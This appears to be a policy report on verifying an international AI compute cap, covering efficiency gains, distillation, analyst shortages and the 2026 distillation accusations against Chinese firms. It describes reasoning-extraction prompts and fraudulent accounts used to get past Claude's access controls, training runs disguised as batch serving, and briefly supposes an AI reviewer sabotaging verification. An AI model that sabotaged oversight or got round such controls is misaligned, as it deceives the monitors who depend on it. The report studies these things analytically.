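The state may also have borrowed the capability through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed only 3% of its training compute. A state that learned from the older 10^26 FLOP model in this way could have stayed far below the cap. (Whether it had permission to use the outputs is a separate question.)

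The example agreement would permit the distillation because it limits individual runs. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes adding the compute behind the larger model to the smaller model's total. Under that rule, the smaller model in the example would exceed 10^26 FLOP, and the same work would be a violation.

The state may instead have started from an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, and improved it with a little further training. In *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available within a year, which is the gap in the example. Scher and colleagues address this in their draft by banning more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training on models that predate the agreement.

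Finally, a model can do better on a test because it uses more compute to answer. On the index that MIRI used, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 when it reasons at length before answering and 41 when it doesn't. An analyst who compared the score of 50 with an older model's score would attribute to training an improvement that came partly from the longer reasoning. For a model that the public can use, she could reduce this error by recording how much text the model generates for each answer.

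### The case of GPT-5

Up to GPT-4, each numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. On its release in August 2025, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, then about five months old, at many useful tasks. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train.

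The explanation is that new techniques for teaching models to reason made post-training far more productive. Until these techniques arrived, in about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. In an illustration by Epoch AI that uses round numbers, a developer that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and no change in post-training spending.

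An analyst who assumed a threefold gain each year would have allowed for a gain of only about 1.6 times in five months. If an agreement had banned runs larger than GPT-4.5's, she would probably have accused OpenAI of breaking it. Better information would not have fully settled the matter, because Epoch AI's conclusion is an outside estimate and covers only the final training run. Counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. An analyst who inferred that GPT-5 took more compute would therefore have been right about the whole programme but wrong about the final run, as many people were with DeepSeek.

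At any given time, developers can also differ greatly in training efficiency. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. OpenAI probably had better methods, since a fivefold gain every month would multiply efficiency by 244 million in a year. The gap between the two companies was larger than a year of progress at the 2024 rate.

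A mediocre model is poor evidence of compliance. A state with inefficient methods could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the cap, to build a model that a better developer could match with a permitted training run. An analyst who judged by capability alone would miss the violation.

### Knowledge that expires

An analyst judges what she sees against what she thinks a rival can do, and that estimate goes out of date quickly. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. (A correction in March lowered recent figures by up to 20%.) Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated from other benchmarks that time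 horizons double about every five months. At that pace, an estimate of a rival's time horizon that was accurate when it was made would be too low by a factor of about five a year later.

Tests also become outdated as models improve. In late 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues judged that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, though they suspected that their method exaggerated the difficulty of new benchmarks. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was among the hardest. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

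Analysts who extend the latest trend can still be misled. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been too low for the following year, because reasoning models arrived at that time. Frontier progress had almost doubled in speed from about April 2024.

An apparent jump in the speed of technical progress is weak evidence of a secret programme. Researchers built a method for detecting accelerations and tested it on simulated data. It usually noticed a doubling in speed within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, it would be only about 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely to report one when it had happened as when it had not. A real acceleration can also happen without a violation, as in 2024, when the cause was an ordinary technical one.

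All these measurements concern models that outsiders could test. Beliefs about a rival's secret work are harder to check, so an analyst may hold them long after they stop being true. She may assume, for example, that a large training run needs one large site. Barnett warns that developers could learn to train a dangerous model across several clusters, each small enough to be legal. An analyst looking for a single big building would miss this kind of training.

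### Rules that age

A compute cap can become outdated even if everyone obeys it. Daley notes that better algorithms could allow a compliant run to produce what the threshold was meant to prevent. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* also acknowledges that dangerous AI will need fewer computing resources over time.

Suppose negotiators set the cap at a tenth of the compute they consider dangerous. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that margin lasts 25 months. It lasts 15 months if the yearly gain is sixfold, nine months if it is 20-fold, and less than seven months if it is 60-fold.

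Once technical progress has removed the safety margin in a 10^25 FLOP limit, a permitted training run can produce the kind of dangerous model the agreement was meant to prevent. An analyst may mistake the danger for evidence that a state exceeded the limit, and her government may then accuse that state even though it can prove it kept to the text. The accusation would fail, although the worry behind it was justified, and the governments would have spent their time arguing about cheating when they needed to change the rule.

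The confusion can also hide a real breach. If a weather agency used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a forecasting model, it would break the example agreement without endangering anyone. An analyst who asked only whether the model was dangerous would wrongly report compliance, and other organisations might conclude that they could ignore the cap too.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out another reason thresholds in existing law become outdated: they stay fixed while the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months. A threshold that legislators set to single out a few exceptional models can soon cover many ordinary ones. Analysts then have more declarations to check, though each gives them less cause for concern.

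### Whether regular updates would solve the problem

Negotiators have anticipated fast technical change. According to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), proposals note that parties would have to revise compute thresholds periodically. The 2023 draft treaty provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year. Scher and colleagues would test models from the monitored training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and use the results to adjust their limits. Analysts could similarly state in their reports which efficiency rate they assumed and when it was last measured.

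Verifying the compute behind permitted training runs would probably help inspectors a good deal in judging capability. Epoch AI blames the wide range of efficiency estimates mainly on poor data, since outsiders often don't know how much compute was used to train a model. Inspectors with verified figures could measure efficiency much more directly. They could also measure it at several scales, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists such measurements among the data that researchers still lack. But they would learn nothing about methods that a state kept for secret runs.

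Choosing a new cap would be harder. To keep the same capability out of reach for another year, the parties would have to lower the cap from 10^25 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^24 if efficiency improves threefold, but to 1.7 × 10^23 if it improves 60-fold. Each government could pick the estimate that suited its own companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests calibrating the cap by testing models, but does not say how an expert panel would choose the number.

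A lower cap also makes violations easier to hide. At the rate assumed earlier, a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 10,000 H100s, while one of 10^24 needs only 1,000, which fit in a building that looks ordinary from above. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. Lowering the cap to keep it relevant to the danger would therefore make it harder for analysts to judge compliance.

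Barnett expects that governments would also need to restrict some research to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. The cap would then become outdated more slowly, but analysts would have to tell permitted research from banned research, which is harder than measuring a training run.

Even without a research ban, the cap might become outdated more slowly than past rates suggest. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest efficiency gains appear only as training runs grow, an agreement that stops runs from growing would also limit those gains. But their experiments went no higher than about 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the cap in the example agreement, so basing a review date on them would be risky.

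## The shortage of analysts who understand AI development

A well-informed analyst could avoid many of the mistakes described so far. She would know that overnight serving can look like training in meter readings, and that an outdated efficiency rate can make a permitted run look like a violation. Few people know all of this, and governments employ very few of them.

### What an analyst has to know

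Judging compliance with the example agreement takes four kinds of knowledge, which people usually acquire in different careers.

| Knowledge | Question it helps to answer | Typical mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Could these chips have done that much computation in the time? | Using a chip's 8-bit speed for a run in 16-bit numbers, which doubles the estimate |
| Operation of training clusters | Is this site training or serving? | Taking batch serving for a training run |
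| Ordinary AI research | Is this experiment unusual for such a company? | Taking work that makes serving cheaper for banned research |
| Treaty interpretation | Does the wording cover what happened? | Counting one interrupted run as two permitted ones |

An interrupted training run shows why judging compliance takes both legal and engineering knowledge. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, stops for a month, and then continues training it with another 8 × 10^24. Engineers save their models at intervals so that they can resume after a fault, and they would probably call this one run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the cap. A lawyer would ask how the agreement defines a run. If it has no definition, she must follow the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) and use the ordinary meaning of the word, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. She needs an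 engineer to explain that ordinary meaning, and without one she might not notice that the second half of the training started from the first.

### Why so few people qualify

Scher thinks inspectors might have to watch tens of thousands of researchers, who are also the obvious people to hire as analysts. His lowest estimate, in the thousands, covers only the technical staff of the leading AI companies, whose work the analysts would be judging.

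However, judging a training run takes less skill than improving on one. An engineer who has run large clusters for a cloud company could do much of the chip accounting without having designed a model. The shortage would be worse under an agreement that restricted research, because only someone who knows the current training methods can recognise a new one.

AI companies keep much of what they know about frontier AI secret because of competition, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It adds that public knowledge tends to circulate among experts and not among government agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the leading models, but its researchers receive no information about how companies train them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They can measure what a model does, but the example agreement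 limits the compute that went into it.

Governments also pay much less than AI companies. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that people who can test models could easily earn more in industry. He wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Short tours would bring in current knowledge, but the government would lose experience of judging compliance each time someone left.

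Having worked in industry can even disqualify a candidate. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the main US centre for testing AI models, four days after he started. It had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, a former Energy Department official, announced his resignation three months later.

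### How many analysts governments have

In the United States, chip accounting would probably fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of AI chips. Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. But BIS's actual staff has shrunk by 101 people, or 19%, since 2024, according to government figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. That implies a staff of about 430 in spring 2026. Only some of them work on chips, because BIS also licenses exports of other goods, such as firearms and fracking equipment.

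The losses included many experienced staff. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in the unit that writes the rules and grants licences changed hands after the start of 2025. The director responsible for semiconductor licensing left, as did at least 15 licensing officers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is trying to grow again, mainly by hiring investigators. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested 226 enforcement positions and 19 for specialised engineers and related staff. The following year it requested 290 agents, 57 enforcement analysts and 38 engineers, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. More agents would help to find smuggled chips, but they would not usually know whether a chip had been used to train models or to serve them.

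Delays at BIS suggest how a shortage of analysts could slow the review of suspected violations. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the administration, complained in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that export licences took an average of 62 days to process in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Staff losses are only one possible cause, since senior officials also insisted on reviewing licences and the government shut down for 43 days. If reviewing a suspected violation also took 62 days, 10,000 H100s could complete two prohibited runs in that time.

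The State Department would probably lead on interpreting the agreement and raising complaints. In July 2025 it laid off 1,107 civil servants and 246 members of the foreign service, and nearly 3,000 people left in all, according to CBS News. Those totals do not show how many worked on arms control, and members of Congress had to ask in a letter which nuclear and chemical weapons experts had gone (Office of Rep. John Garamendi, 2025). Alex Bell, a former official, said in a news report republished by OAIMA that the cuts included "key experts on nuclear testing, nuclear verification". Arms control staffing had been falling since 1999, when the department absorbed a separate arms control agency, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. The department has since set up a Bureau of Emerging Threats, which Under Secretary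 DiNanno (2026) described to the Senate, but public evidence does not show how many of its staff could assess a training run.

The centre that Burns briefly led, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent head and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The story calls the centre "tiny" but gives no headcount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. If the institute has roughly 100 employees, as The New York Times reported, CAISSI has about 30 at most. Both staffs could be larger, because the institute claims more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams.

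CAISI's staff are unusually strong and include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But the group is so small that losing even a few such people matters. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the government's AI plan assigns it, which does not include verifying a treaty.

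Intelligence agencies seldom publish the size of individual units, so outsiders have a hard time telling how large their AI teams are. The New York Times reports that China has an institute similar to Britain's but does not give its size. American officials would have reason to care about the institute's expertise, because Chinese analysts would be judging American compliance and could also raise false alarms.

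Whether 30 or even 100 experts would be enough depends largely on the number of false alarms. Suppose each one takes an expert two days to resolve, and an expert works 220 days a year. Across the 1,000 declared sites, the sequential test on power readings would produce one false alarm a day by chance, which would occupy three or four experts. If batch serving set off the alarm at 20 more sites every night, the work would need about 70 experts in all, not counting any who look for undeclared sites.

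### How scarcity produces errors

An analyst can rule out only the explanations she has thought of. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. When the diagram left out several major causes, people should have attributed nearly half of the failures to "all other problems" but attributed only about 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

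If the base rate of violations is 10% and the test in the earlier example wrongly flags only 5% of compliant sites, an alarm has a 67% chance of being correct. If batch serving, which the analyst has never heard of, raises the false alarm rate to 20%, that chance falls to 33% without her noticing.

Generalists who know that they lack expertise may rely on one specialist who seems sure. In 2004 the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone found that people tended to prefer an overconfident financial adviser to one whose confidence matched his accuracy. But a specialist can be wrong, as happened in a dispute about Iraq. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of aluminium tubes for conventional rockets. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, while centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy thought rockets more likely. The US Army's rocket specialists strengthened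 the CIA's case by judging that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. The Silberman–Robb commission, which investigated the intelligence failure, concluded in 2005 that the army analysts could and should have examined the question more thoroughly.

Agencies that each consult an expert may be consulting the same one. Jade Leung is both the chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's AI adviser. If the prime minister asked the institute and his adviser for their judgments, both might reflect her opinion.

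Officials can greatly overestimate the chance of a violation if they don't realize that several agencies relied on the same expert. Suppose the chance is initially 4%, and five agencies each report a violation. If each report is three times as likely when there was a violation as when there wasn't, five independent reports would raise the probability to 91%. If all five agencies were repeating one expert's view, it should rise only to 11%. In a 2019 experiment, Sami Yousif and colleagues found that several articles citing one original source persuaded people about as well as articles citing different sources. Later work by Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues suggests that people do better when they can clearly see that sources are independent. But an official reading five classified reports may not know who advised on each.

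Experts borrowed from industry bring its assumptions with them, whether or not they have a commercial motive. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western analysts missed Iraq's large programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so experts did not expect anyone to choose it. An engineer from an American AI company might similarly overlook a training run on thousands of old chips, because no company she knows would train a model that way. The same assumptions can also cause false alarms, as the doubts about DeepSeek's small cluster showed.

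Excluding people who have worked in industry would not be a good remedy. The British institute's scientific leaders have run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and without such experience the institute would have more trouble recognising ordinary research. But the shortage of analysts removes the chance to compare those from industry with equally qualified people who learned the subject elsewhere.

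### Outside researchers and AI tools

Governments can use experts they don't employ. Epoch AI already estimates chip stocks and the power of data centres, and publishes its methods and corrections so others can find its mistakes. Scher points out that the IAEA routinely analyses public scientific literature, and he thinks monitors could do the same with AI research.

The work of outside groups makes the shortage less severe than it appears from government staffing figures, especially for chip accounting. But these groups see no classified evidence and cannot demand a company's training logs. They may also be less independent of one another than they appear. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on Epoch AI's count of the world's chips, so an agency that consulted both their work and Epoch AI's would still have only one count. Violators can also learn from published methods what to hide, such as the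 cooling fans that Epoch AI counts in satellite images.

AI tools could save experts a lot of time. The Institute for Progress notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, and a tool could do the first reading. It could also suggest innocent explanations that a generalist would miss. However, if every agency used the same model, they could all repeat its mistakes, as they could if they shared an expert, and analysts might trust it too much because they lacked the knowledge to check it. Scher adds that monitors would need to know that an AI reviewer was not trying to sabotage verification.

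The saving in experts could still be worthwhile. In the example with 20 sites running batch jobs every night, a tool that reliably recognised those jobs from the operators' records would cut the number of experts needed from about 70 to three or four. Before relying on it, monitors would have to test it on real batch jobs and on training runs disguised as batch jobs, and they would need experts to create the disguises.

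## AI firms as sources on their rivals

A government with few experts of its own will often first hear of a suspected violation from a company that competes with the suspect. The company may know more than any official, but it usually gains if officials believe it, so an analyst has to weigh its motives as well as its evidence.

### What firms can see

A developer that sells access to its model can see the requests customers send, including those from a rival trying to copy the model. It buys chips from the same few suppliers as its competitors, so its managers hear who has placed a large order and who is offering banned chips. Many of its staff used to work with people now at rival firms and may recognise their former colleagues' methods in a new model.

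An AI firm's records of the requests it receives are first-hand evidence. Gossip is less reliable, as Alexandr Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s showed, and what people know about a former employer goes out of date.

Most of the recent accusations are about distillation, which the example agreement permits. Proof of distillation would often help the accused state, because it would explain how a permitted training run could have produced a good model. But Anthony Aguirre has proposed counting the original model's compute too, and under that rule the same proof could establish a violation.

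### What a firm gains from an accusation

The most direct gain from accusing a rival is a restriction on that rival. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling them. Anthropic's letter to two senators also asked Congress to penalise Chinese developers responsible for distillation and to close loopholes in the chip controls, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

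A firm may also want lighter rules for itself. Anthropic's letter asked Congress to make it easier for American developers to share information about threats, because the company thinks antitrust rules discourage such sharing. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled and asked for relief from American states' AI laws.

Investors also give AI firms a reason to allege copying, which is a more reassuring explanation for a low-cost rival's success than better engineering. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $380 billion when it first accused Chinese companies by name in February 2026. The accused companies also had money at stake. MiniMax had listed its shares in January and Moonshot was reportedly seeking a $10 billion valuation, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026).

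An accusation may still be true, since a company whose model really had been copied would ask for the same restrictions. Its value as evidence depends on how often the company would make the accusation if it were untrue.

### How far a report should change an analyst's mind

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has broken an agreement. The table shows the results of applying Bayes' rule to four hypothetical sources.

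| Source | Reports a violation if there was one | Reports one if there was none | Chance of a violation after a report | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Eager firm | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Eager firm that misses almost nothing | 99% | 60% | 15% | 0.3% |
| The accused firm itself | 10% | 0.1% | 92% | 9% |

The careful and eager firms catch the same share of real violations, but the eager firm's report is much weaker evidence because it would often report a violation even if none had occurred. Its silence is also slightly weaker evidence of compliance. A habitual accuser's silence is good evidence that there is nothing to find only if the accuser rarely misses a violation, as in the third row, though people sometimes draw that conclusion from any habitual accuser's silence.

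The last row describes a statement against interest. A firm that admits a violation risks punishment, so it would rarely admit one falsely, which makes the admission strong evidence. This is why DeepSeek's admission that it owned A100 chips was more persuasive than its rivals' claims. A firm's silence is almost no evidence either way, since guilty and innocent firms both usually keep quiet.

Some admissions harm the people who make them less than they seem to. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. The admission embarrassed him, but it also made the practice look normal, which helps anyone accused of it. Engadget took the story from an announcement by OpenAI, an interested party, but anyone could check it against a court transcript.

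The third column of the table is hard to estimate in practice because nobody seems to have measured how often AI firms make false accusations. An analyst who puts the rate at 10% and another who puts it at 60% will disagree about every report.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns about DeepSeek privately soon after the company released R1, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways around its defences. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's claim that Chinese firms were using "third-party routers" to get past access restrictions. OpenAI published little evidence for these claims that outsiders could check.

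Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* named only DeepSeek, the best known of the three, in its headline. But DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the alleged exchanges, or 1%, while MiniMax accounted for 13 million.

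To judge the accusation, an analyst has to separate four claims, because Anthropic's evidence is much better for some than for others.

1. Someone extracted answers from Claude systematically. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. Ordinary customers would seldom do this, and Anthropic is in the best position to notice.
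2. The named companies were responsible. Anthropic matched data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced other accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. This could be very strong evidence, but Anthropic published no logs, and its one sample prompt only approximates the real ones.
3. The companies trained models on the answers. Here Anthropic relied largely on the content and timing of the requests. When it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic there within 24 hours. A company collecting training data would do that, but so would software that always picks the newest model.
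4. Their progress depends on distillation "in significant part". Anthropic did not measure this.

The number of exchanges isn't enough to judge the fourth claim. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its 150,000 exchanges would add up to 0.002% of that if each had 2,000 tokens. But DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good answers could matter a great deal at that stage.

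The totals are also hard to interpret. Anthropic says that resellers mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, but doesn't explain how it separated them. In its June letter, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba's operators between 22 April and 5 June. In September, it extended its accusations to seven companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and counted 151 million exchanges between May and July. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) puts the number of accounts at just over 3,500. The periods overlap, but these figures don't show whether the second total includes the first or why it involves so many fewer accounts.

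At the peak of the May-to-July campaign, the accounts averaged more than 800 exchanges each per day, almost three million in total, which points to automated use. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that the accounts shared a fixed instruction for making Claude reveal its reasoning, which Anthropic took as proof of a single coordinated effort. The shared instruction is good evidence that one operator ran the accounts, but it doesn't identify the operator.

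Anthropic also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. That would deceive the customers, but it counts as distillation only if the companies kept the answers for training. Anthropic did accuse Moonshot of extracting Claude's reasoning.

### How the accused answered

DeepSeek had addressed part of the accusation in 2025, when it told the reviewers of its R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model could have contained text written by AI. Other researchers have since used similar methods to teach models to reason without OpenAI's data, which shows that DeepSeek could have done the same but doesn't prove that it did.

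China's commerce ministry replied in September 2026, after three American security agencies had made the accusation official. It called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies apply to Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry thus disputed both the facts and whether they amounted to wrongdoing. The rule in question was mainly the American companies' terms of use, which neither government had agreed to enforce for the other. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to AP, according to its article *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

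China's side also relied on sources with a stake in the dispute. In June, the state newspaper Global Times asked an expert about the accusation against Alibaba, and he attributed it to American anxiety about losing technological dominance. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, identify him as a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. Less than three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime among the seven companies it accused.

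Another common reply is that American developers took other people's work first. For example, music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics, and the company is contesting the cases. This reply is relevant to whether Anthropic is consistent, but not to whether Alibaba copied Claude.

### What the government's confirmation added

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. These agencies can intercept communications and question witnesses, so their agreement with Anthropic could be valuable independent evidence.

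Their published case conflicts with public release dates. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. Part of the mismatch may arise because they used "R1" and "V3" to include later versions, such as the R1-0528 and V3.1 models that NIST describes testing. But DeepSeek still could not have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025.

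The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on. Learning from that model's answers would normally be allowed, so at least one entry may describe permitted work.

These errors don't make the main accusation false. The agencies may have merged several sources carelessly, or withheld good evidence to protect how they obtained it. But their section on DeepSeek cites only DeepSeek's own report, which it uses for the cost of training, and gives no source for the claim of distillation. They also conclude from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' work, although the number of requests doesn't measure how much each model improved.

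As of 26 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, the disclosures still did not measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector. Someone probably extracted Claude's answers on a large scale, and Anthropic may well have identified the right companies. There is much less public evidence that these companies' progress depends mainly on copying.

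### Several reports with one origin

By autumn 2026 an official could have read about distillation in company posts, testimony to Congress, a White House memo, a security advisory and dozens of news stories, many of which relied on information from the same few companies. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign actors of distillation. ASIS International notes that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic have also told a House committee about the practice. Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to Congress that month, cited a letter from OpenAI and a report by Google's security researchers.

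Five reports that all repeat a claim by the eager firm in the table are like agencies that consult the same expert. Together they should raise a 10% suspicion only to 14%, as much as one report would. Five independent reports from equally eager firms would raise it to 46%.

Evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic is only partly independent. Each company monitors its own computers, so they observe different requests. But Anthropic shares technical indicators with other developers and the authorities, and it has agreed with OpenAI and Google to exchange information on distillation. If Anthropic wrongly linked an internet address to DeepSeek and passed it on, OpenAI could find the same address in its records and appear to confirm the mistake. Anthropic's February post cited corroboration from "industry partners" without naming them, so a reader can't tell how independent they were.

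A claim can also sound worse when news outlets repeat it. Infobae reported that Anthropic had attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Exame described the same exchanges as more than 12 million distillation "attacks". A reader who saw both stories might mistake Exame's for a separate, more serious finding.

### Anthropic, Nvidia and smuggled chips

Hearing from firms with opposite interests may not settle a question. In April 2025 Anthropic urged the US government to keep and strengthen a rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to much of the world. It argued that smuggling was a serious problem, citing smugglers who had hidden processors in a false pregnancy bump and packed graphics cards with live lobsters.

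Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the following month that there was no evidence that chips were being diverted. Nvidia would have lost sales under the rule, while Anthropic sold no chips and competed with Chinese developers that wanted them.

Both smuggling stories came from real seizures, but press reports describe the seized goods as ordinary desktop processors and old graphics cards. The seizures confirmed that people smuggle electronics, which nobody doubted, but provided almost no evidence of how many AI chips reach China. Nvidia's ridicule was no more informative, because refuting the strangest examples doesn't refute the general claim.

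Later evidence favoured Anthropic's broader point. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. A Texas businessman had pleaded guilty, which went against his own interest, although defendants sometimes plead guilty in return for a shorter sentence. Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The exact number is uncertain, but even the bottom of Epoch's range is far too large to be consistent with Huang's denial.

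The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two weeks after Anthropic's post, that it would withdraw the rule anyway. Anthropic was right about smuggling, although its examples were poor evidence that AI chips were being smuggled. An analyst who dismissed the claim because the company wanted the rule would have been wrong.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

An anonymous accuser poses a different problem, because an analyst can't tell what they have to gain. In July 2025 an account called HonestAGI claimed on the code-sharing site GitHub that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Both models' parameters were public, so anyone could examine them.

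HonestAGI measured how widely certain parameters varied in each layer of Huawei's Pangu and an Alibaba model. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huawei's laboratory denied having built Pangu by further training another company's model and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Some of Pangu's code carried Alibaba's copyright notice, but developers often reuse code without reusing a model's parameters.

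HonestAGI had published its method, so critics could test it. Commenters on GitHub reported that the same calculation gave correlations of 0.84 to 0.87 between models from different companies that nobody had accused of copying. If unrelated models often score that highly, 0.927 is suspicious but far from conclusive. A larger comparison could show how often unrelated models exceed 0.927, which is the false alarm rate an analyst would need.

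A few days later, an anonymous person claiming to work at the laboratory accused colleagues of copying other companies' models under pressure to show results. An employee could have known this first-hand and would have risked their job by writing it. But outsiders could not confirm who the writer was, and an employee with a grudge could have made the same accusation. The public evidence still does not settle whether Huawei copied Qwen.

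Alibaba, the supposed victim, did not immediately comment. Its silence is little evidence against the accusation, because Alibaba had released this Qwen model under a licence that lets others build on it and so had little reason to complain even if the story was true.

### When a model gives a rival's name

A model identifying itself as a rival's product is among the weakest evidence of copying, though it is the most popular. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, and many concluded that DeepSeek had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. But the web contains many conversations in which an AI system identifies itself as ChatGPT, and any model trained on those pages may learn to do the same. A year earlier, Google's Gemini had sometimes answered in Chinese that it was a product of the Chinese company Baidu.

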